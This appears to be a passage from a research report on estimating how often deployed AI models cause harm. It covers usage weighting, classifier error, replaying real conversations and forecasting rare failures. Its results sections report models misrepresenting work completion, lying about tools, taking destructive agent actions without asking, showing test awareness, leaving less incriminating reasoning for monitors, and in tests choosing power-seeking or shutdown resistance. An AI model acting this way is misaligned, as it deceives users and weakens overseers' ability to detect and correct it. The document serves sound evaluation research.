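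They also estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, assuming it had the same users and uses as Claude. That assumption matters because the rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which makes up around 40% of Claude's traffic. A companion app built on the same model would presumably have a much higher overall rate.

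### A count of what agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence on how likely a failure is to cause harm, a later step in the chain. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API and had Claude judge each one from its context. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

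These rates are low per action, but the rates per task could be much higher. If irreversible actions were scattered at random, a session of 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster, since agents that write to customers do it repeatedly and many coding agents never do. Anthropic can't check this from the sample because it can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions.

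The 73% is also an upper limit. When the researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand, they found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it detected no involvement. Involvement was lower for difficult tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), so applying the average to all failures would understate harm if failures are more common in difficult tasks.

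Exposure also changes as people get used to a product. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have had 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving steps in advance to watching and intervening, which may work well for code they can test but not for an email that has already been sent. An estimate of the chance of harm based on a product's first months may not hold a year later, even if the model stays the same.

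### Weighting failure rates by prevalence

Once usage data have supplied the prevalence of each category, the overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

> overall failure rate = sum over categories of (prevalence × failure rate in that category)

Yu and colleagues calculate this for several models. They take failure rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark that records how often a model refuses requests in various prohibited categories, and prevalence from WildChat. They count every answer that is not a refusal as a failure. For Claude 3 Haiku, this gives (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115 for sexual content and (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 = 0.0012 for violence. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is more useful today than the results.

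| Claude 3 Haiku | Refusal rate | Failure rate | Share of WildChat messages | Failures per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |

(A table in the main text of the paper swaps the refusal rates for sexual content and violence. The values here follow its appendix.)

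On the benchmark, the failure rates for sexual content and violence are similar, at 19.4% and 15.2%. After weighting, sexual content accounts for almost ten times as many failures as violence. Its benchmark failure rate is 9 times that of self-harm, but after weighting it accounts for about 1,000 times as many failures. The weighted total is about 12,800 failures per million messages, or 1.3%, and nine-tenths of these failures involve sexual content.

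This result doesn't justify ignoring self-harm, because the sum counts failures without weighting them by severity. If the average self-harm failure did 1,000 times as much damage as the average failure involving sexual content, the two categories would contribute equally to the expected loss. That ratio could be reasonable when one outcome is a death and the other is an explicit story that an adult asked for. The sum also leaves out failures in categories outside the table, such as wrong answers about medicines.

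A more serious objection is that the two sources may cover different kinds of request. The benchmark consists of requests a model should refuse, while the WildChat shares come from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags messages by subject. A flagged message about self-harm may come from someone asking for help, in which case refusing would be the failure. The 2.2% failure rate would then apply to a different group of messages from those that make up the 0.05%. The shares also add up to more than the 6.05% of user messages that the classifier flagged, presumably because some messages fall into two categories, so the total includes some failures twice.

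The choice of dataset can matter even more. Zhao and colleagues ran the same classifier on other public datasets, and it flagged 3.08% of user messages in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large set of real conversations, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a set of conversations that people chose to share. Sexual content makes up 0.08% of ShareGPT, compared with 5.93% of WildChat. Using ShareGPT's prevalence instead of WildChat's lowers the estimate of Claude 3 Haiku's failures involving sexual content from 11,500 per million messages to about 155.

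The rate in WildChat is probably far above the average for ordinary chatbots. WildChat required no account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this anonymity attracted people who wanted content they would avoid requesting elsewhere. They also expect technical users to be overrepresented, because the service ran on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and links to it circulated on Reddit. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the bias and claim only that even rough prevalence figures can change how a benchmark result is interpreted. That claim is sound, but an absolute number of failures calculated from WildChat could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

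The measured prevalence of a use depends on how its category is defined, even when the conversations are the same. Zhao and colleagues classified 6.7% of a sample of English WildChat conversations as coding. Tamkin and colleagues, using Clio, put coding at 15% to 25% in every dataset they examined, including WildChat. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but some requests also fit more than one category. A request to explain an error message, for example, could reasonably count as coding or as a factual question.

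### Classifier error in rare categories

A classifier has two error rates that affect a count. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. The rate of flagged messages combines them:

> flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

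> corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 belongs to a category, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A million messages contain 100 true cases, of which the classifier flags 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 messages. Counting all 1,090 flags as true cases would overestimate the number of messages in the category elevenfold, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of the messages.

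The correction recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000 only if the analyst knows the false-positive rate very precisely. An analyst who believes it is 0.09% instead of 0.1% gets 2.1 in 10,000, and one who believes it is 0.11% gets a negative rate. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the analyst would need about 380,000 messages known not to belong to the category. The same error hardly matters for a common category. If 5% of messages belonged to it, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add only about 950 false flags for every 45,000 true ones.

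Checking only the flagged messages takes much less work. If a careful reader goes through the 1,090 flags and confirms 90, dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the 100 true cases. Where privacy rules forbid people from reading the messages, a stronger model can check them. If it confirmed all the true flags and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false ones, about 10 false flags would remain beside the 90 true ones. However, the two models may make the same mistakes, and the second check would then remove fewer errors than expected. The sensitivity is also hard to measure, because the 10 missed cases in this example are among almost a million unflagged messages.

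Sharma and colleagues' two-stage method follows this logic, and they tested both stages. The first kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. If severe cases were lost at the same rate, the severe rate should be about 0.084% instead of 0.076%. In the second stage, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a model that rates a moderate case as severe is still within one level. They analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, while the severe rate implies only about 1,140 severe ones in the whole sample. If the model had wrongly rated 600 moderate cases as severe, more than half of the severe ones would be errors. The study's confidence intervals, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for adopted beliefs, account for sampling error but not for rating errors like these.

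Some mistakes showed up in the clusters. One category was meant for users who treat the model as an authority over them, for example by calling it "Master". But in a sample of 539 conversations placed in that category, the second-largest group was of users who made the model call *them* "Master".

Errors can also make a count too low. Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers on the user messages in WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% as toxic and OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of messages. The prevalences that Yu and colleagues took from OpenAI's classifier alone may therefore be too low for WildChat itself, even if WildChat's users ask for such content unusually often.

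### What the records leave out

Most published counts of conversations cover consumers. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business plans and all API customers, and Anthropic did the same in its later work with outside researchers. These counts would miss the invented pharmacy app, which uses its model through an API, although it causes a hundred times as much harm as the general chatbot. Anthropic's agent study does cover the API, but the researchers could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. They suspect that many apparent data thefts were security tests, and they could not know whether an agent's cryptocurrency trades went through.

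Users' privacy choices remove other records. For one study of Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may well bring more sensitive matters to the model, and nobody can check this from the data of those who opted in. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own hardware sends the developer no records. This gap probably matters most for deliberate misuse, since an attacker has good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs. Sharma and colleagues also removed conversations with signs of malicious intent, so their rates don't cover misuse either.

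Retained records usually end when the conversation does, and they cover only a person's use of one company's products. Someone who asks three companies' chatbots the same question appears as a separate user in each company's records, and none of the companies can see whether the other two gave a warning.

### Who can see the data

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each chose its own questions and received only clusters and counts drawn from about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that would help people break its rules, but it could not block unwelcome findings. It altered or removed less than 5% of the clusters in each study. It also asked privacy researchers at Imperial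 College London to try to identify users from the results, and in two weeks they identified no one.

The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people handing over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. If the finding holds, harm estimates that assume most errors occur in trivial work are too low. The group had to rely on Claude to classify which tasks were consequential. The researchers could test their questions only on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

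OpenAI regularly publishes figures on how people use ChatGPT, called OpenAI Signals, including breakdowns by region and age group. OpenAI says that software removes personal details from messages before classifiers sort them, and that no researcher reads the text. Such figures are useful for estimating the number of uses and for comparing broad categories. An outsider who wants to know how common a narrow situation is, such as questions about combining medicines, depends on the company having chosen to count it.

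Self-driving cars show how better access to usage data makes it possible to calculate rates of harm. Lin and colleagues point out that US crash reports don't include mileage, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate. A study of Waymo's robotaxis could compare their crash rates with those of human drivers because it used the company's records of 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and independent replication where possible, but they don't reject such evidence just because it comes from the operator.

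Without such records, outsiders have to estimate exposure from partial sources. For example, Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating exposure to fraud with cloned voices by combining census data on age with surveys of how many people have encountered a scam. If there are no usable data, they ask experts for a plausible range, and they recommend giving no estimate if that range spans more than a factor of 100.

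Yu and colleagues made such an estimate for US teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. They multiplied a published figure of 5.4 million such teenagers by an assumed number of conversations a month, each platform's share of users, and the share of teenagers with each problem in a national survey. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%.

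The estimate assumes that teenagers raise each problem with a chatbot in proportion to how many of them have it. They may be more willing to discuss low mood than a suicide attempt, or they may turn to a chatbot specifically for problems they can't tell anyone else about. Such an error would change the estimated number of conversations for both companies but not the ratio between them, as long as users of the two products behave alike. The ratio depends much more on the platform shares. If Claude's true share were 6% instead of 3%, the ratio would fall from 14 to 7.

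## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer can test a model on recorded conversations to avoid mismatches between a benchmark's requests and those in the developer's usage records. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which estimates a new model's failure rates by having it answer real conversations recorded with an earlier model. Risky situations turn up in a random sample about as often as they do in use, so the share of replies that fail already reflects both how common those situations are and how often the model fails in them. The chance that a failure causes harm still needs a separate estimate.

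### The procedure

Williams and colleagues set out the following steps.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any that matter to the list.
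4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, meaning a set of instructions with which another model decides whether a reply counts. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user of the invented chatbot exchanged several messages with the old model about back pain and then asked whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The new model receives the whole exchange, including the old model's replies, and answers only the last question. The user never sees this answer.

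The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the others are kinds of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that was not done. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the main test was the forecast for GPT-5.4.

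### Measuring the error of a forecast

A forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies is a bad one if the true rate is 2 and a good one if it is 19. Williams and colleagues therefore measure error as a ratio, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike:

> multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast)

If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. A perfect forecast has an error of 1.

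The ratio breaks down when a sample contains no cases at all, because it then involves dividing by zero. The researchers therefore add half a case to every count, a correction known as Jeffreys smoothing. With K flagged replies out of N:

> smoothed rate = (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1)

For a very rare category, a single flagged reply in 200,000 can triple the estimated rate, from 0.25 per 100,000 with no cases to 0.75 with one. Large errors in these categories may therefore be due to chance.

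### Rises and falls

A developer about to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, the test made of conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Across all tracked categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

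Part of the gap comes from how Williams and colleagues scored ties. Every model passed every extremism case in Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change in any of the three releases, and the researchers counted all three predictions as misses. In the other ten comparisons, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. The simulation's three correct predictions about extremism were based on only a few flagged replies. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts 16. The simulation still looks better, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

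### Compared with assuming no change

Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
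| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though the rate tripled. It did worst on calculator hacking, the use of the web browser as a calculator. That forecast was 21 times too low and implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2, but the rate tripled.

The simplest alternative to the simulation is to forecast that every rate will stay the same. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast, but the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of cases that actually occurred. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two forecasts were equally good, a result at least this favourable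 to the simulation would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time. Common misbehaviours have the most influence on the average. The simulation would have come out ahead if fabricated facts were excluded, and much further behind if lying about tools were excluded.

Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation had a smaller error than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. This split is less informative than it looks, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5 times in the first group and by less in the second, and nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into. The simulation does give some warning of which rates will change, which a forecast of no change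 cannot.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Any forecast that puts the common and rare categories roughly in order will correlate strongly with the actual rates, because those rates vary widely, from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 alone. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

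The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not strictly predictions made before release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, which beat neither assuming no change (p = 0.64) nor rates derived from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These did better (p = 0.20 and 0.006). The team later found two mistakes that had made the simulation look more accurate, including a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts (74 instead of 267.7). Correcting them raised the p-values to 0.66 and 0.047. Because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues don't treat the second result as confirmation.

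### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because users of the new model have different conversations from users of the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it answer conversations recorded with GPT-5.4 itself. Here the model and the traffic are the same as in reality, so apart from chance, any gap between the replayed rate and the real one must come from the replay environment. The gap between this replay and the original one, which used GPT-5.2 conversations, shows the effect of the change in traffic. The two parts multiply:

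> forecast ÷ actual = (replay of new traffic ÷ actual) × (replay of old traffic ÷ replay of new traffic)

The two errors can also partly cancel. If a poor environment halves the estimated rate and older traffic raises it by half, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the actual rate, which is closer than it would be with either error alone.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay system generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay environment but can't know what users will ask next month. However, the finding that changes in traffic had little effect applies to successive versions of one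 product, and the GPT-5.4 outcomes came from only the second and third weeks after release.

Rates also drift while a model is in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this weekly variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and now think it would have been better to use only the most recent ones.

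### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tool results.

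They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the tool simulator up to four aids: the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw a real and a simulated ending of the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

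A simulation can give the wrong failure rates even when a judge can't tell it from real use, especially if the judge and the simulator are the same model. A more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the rates only just agreed within the margins of error. The sample included only sessions whose code the researchers could restore in full, which may leave out the messiest work.

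### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have a company's records, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that Zhao and colleagues collected in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each respond to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of how often each model would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

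Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge deception. When the graders worked without it, the average error for deception and similar misconduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

The averages hide some very large errors. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. In the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme errors probably account for much of that difference, but it is consistent with the content of WildChat, where about two-thirds of the sampled conversations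 have no more than two user messages and 3% are only a greeting.

WildChat does seem useful for comparing models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 of its prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. The results ranked 11 of the models almost identically to published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because everyday conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults such as overconfidence. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

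### Use in later releases

OpenAI used the method before it published the study. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report from April, forecasts that 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy. It calls the method experimental and says the estimates sometimes have significant biases. The forecast excludes ChatGPT's other safeguards, so users should see a lower rate.

Nobody has fairly checked that forecast against reality. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed the simulation so much by July that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the April estimates. The card's forecast for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, while the April figure for GPT-5.5 amounts to 56. But the replays showed no significant difference between the two models in this category, so most of the drop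 presumably comes from the change in measurement. OpenAI says it will prioritize checking its forecasts, but for now the published evidence of their accuracy comes largely from the original study.

The July card reports that when GPT-5.5 answered its own traffic in the new simulation, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI therefore compares one replay with another, which removes any bias that affects both models equally. It forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in bad responses on mental health. Two kinds of deception also became less common. But OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than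 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for testing many categories. With about 20 categories, it should expect two such results even if nothing had changed.

In the same card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, when used as a coding agent, would more often take "severity 3" actions. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI also monitored its employees' real use of the model and found increases similar in size to those forecast, which is better evidence for the method than fooling a judge.

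The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If we treat the two counts as independent, sampling error alone gives a range of about 30% to 70% for the true reduction, so an improvement is very likely but its size is uncertain.

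The flags may not mean the same thing for both models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Excluding the tasks where either model showed this awareness made little difference, and Astra still received 57% fewer flags. A harder problem is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' did. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because the monitor could detect less of its misbehaviour. This is probably a bigger problem for quiet deception than for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can recognise without the reasoning.

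### What a replay misses

The ChatGPT study covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Estimating the rate of harm at a hospital that sends scanned letters to the model through the API would require replaying that hospital's traffic.

Comparing a forecast with the rate measured after release also doesn't test the graders. If a grader misses half of all dangerous answers in both the replay and real use, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while both are half the true rate. A match shows that the replay resembles real use, but the graders' accuracy has to be tested separately against careful human readers.

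Old conversations can't show what people will do with abilities the old model lacked. If the invented chatbot's next version could identify pills from a video, users would hold their medicine up to the camera, and no replay of earlier chats would contain that request. Conversations also develop differently when a new model writes the replies. Someone who gets warmer answers may confide more, and a replay that generates only one reply stops before that happens. The GPT-5.4 forecast for emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the model, was too low by a factor of three, though the study doesn't show whether this caused the error.

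A replay's sample size limits how rare a failure it can measure. OpenAI puts this limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, and more than a third of such samples would contain no cases.

For failures that nobody has listed in advance, the limit is higher. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated search will detect a new kind of misbehaviour once the sample contains at least ten examples. If so, 700,000 conversations can rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The main evidence for the assumption is that the search, run in retrospect, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. That behaviour was relatively common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search finds rare ones.

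If users of the invented chatbot send ten messages per conversation, its dangerous answers about medicines occur once in 500,000 messages. A replay of 200,000 messages would probably contain no such answers, even though they injure four people a month. In the pharmacy app, where they occur once in 5,000 messages, a replay of the same size would contain about 40.

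## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Several methods published since 2024 try to estimate rates far below that limit.

### What a clean test rules out

If a system fails in a share p of uses and the trials are independent, all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

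> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

> p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100 million uses would take 300 million trials without a failure, three times the number of uses.

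The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A true rate of zero fits a test with no failures as well as any other rate does. Choosing a single figure below the limit requires a prior, which is a view, formed before the test, of which rates are plausible.

It is easy to run trials that are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 questions asked 100 times each, and the system either always fails a given question or never does. The test then contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. A developer who has fixed the failures found in one test also needs new questions for the next.

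The trials also have to represent the uses the bound will cover. If the general chatbot completes 10,000 trials on random conversations without a failure, it could still produce up to 3,000 failures of all kinds in its 10 million conversations a month. If it completes 10,000 trials on questions about combining medicines without a failure, the bound for those questions is 0.03%. Users ask only 5,000 of them a month, so the chatbot would produce at most 1.5 such failures a month. This limit is far tighter, but it applies only to failures on those questions.

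### Getting more information from queries that pass

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer a thousand times and then a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to learn more from a test with no failures. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether the query passed. Two queries may both pass a test even though one fails 1 time in 100 and the other 1 time in a billion.

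The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the failures. If 99,999 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million and one more has a probability of 1 in 10, that one query contributes 99% of the expected failures. As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so in a fairly regular way. Their method has five steps.

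1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and give each a rarity. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest counts as 1 in 1,001, the second highest as 2 in 1,001, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through those ten points: log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

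The double logarithm in step 2 puts the highest scores on a scale where they tend to follow a line. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this scale.

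In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the last two from extending the line.

| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

The score rises by about 0.41 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. Yet among 100,000 such queries, the worst one is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts.

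### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments were about instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances or procedures. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries that tried to extract the instructions. The researchers then calculated how likely each of four Claude models was to reply with one particular sentence containing that information. Two of the four were base models without safety training. The researchers fitted the line to results from between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared its forecasts with the results for 10,000 or more.

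The baseline method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. Ordinary queries therefore affect its forecast for extreme ones. The errors below were averaged in orders of magnitude, then converted to factors.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
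| Chance of at least one failure if each query gets one answer | 19 | 330 |

The average error, a factor of 47, is small compared with the range of the probabilities, which spanned tens of orders of magnitude because one exact sentence is only one of countless possible replies. Forecasting 10⁻²⁰ when the truth is 10⁻²² is an error of a factor of 100, but it would not affect any decision. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. When the researchers went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were. The straight line was too low 34% of the time, and the baseline was too low 72% of the time.

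The third quantity in the table is the closest to what the chain needs, and it can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a failure. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword that a useful answer would need, which is a more realistic measure than one fixed sentence. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In some cases, the worst query's elicitation probability was below one half in the test but above it in the larger set. The method predicted 75% of these crossings.

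Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions in which a model could seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 for the new method and 0.12 for the baseline. These averages make the method look slightly better than it is, because they include questions on which the model already favoured the bad choice during the test. On the other questions, where a developer would need a forecast, the error was 0.14 for the new method and 0.18 for the baseline.

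None of these forecasts covers more than about three orders of magnitude. The largest set had 500,000 queries, while popular chatbots receive billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far because a few more powers of ten add little distance on a logarithmic plot. But a rare type of query can first appear anywhere in that range. Their test and deployment queries also came from the same generator, so the experiments could not show what happens when the mix of queries changes.

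### Why the forecast runs high, and when it runs low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains both kinds of error mathematically. It traces the tendency to over-predict to step 3 of the method. This step treats the top score among 1,000 queries as a 1-in-1,001 event, but in half of all tests that score is rarer than 1 in 1,443. On a logarithmic scale, the mismatch is largest for the top score and smaller for the ones below it, so the fitted scores rise too fast with rarity and the forecast is too high on average. This is consistent with the finding that only 34% of the original misuse forecasts were too low.

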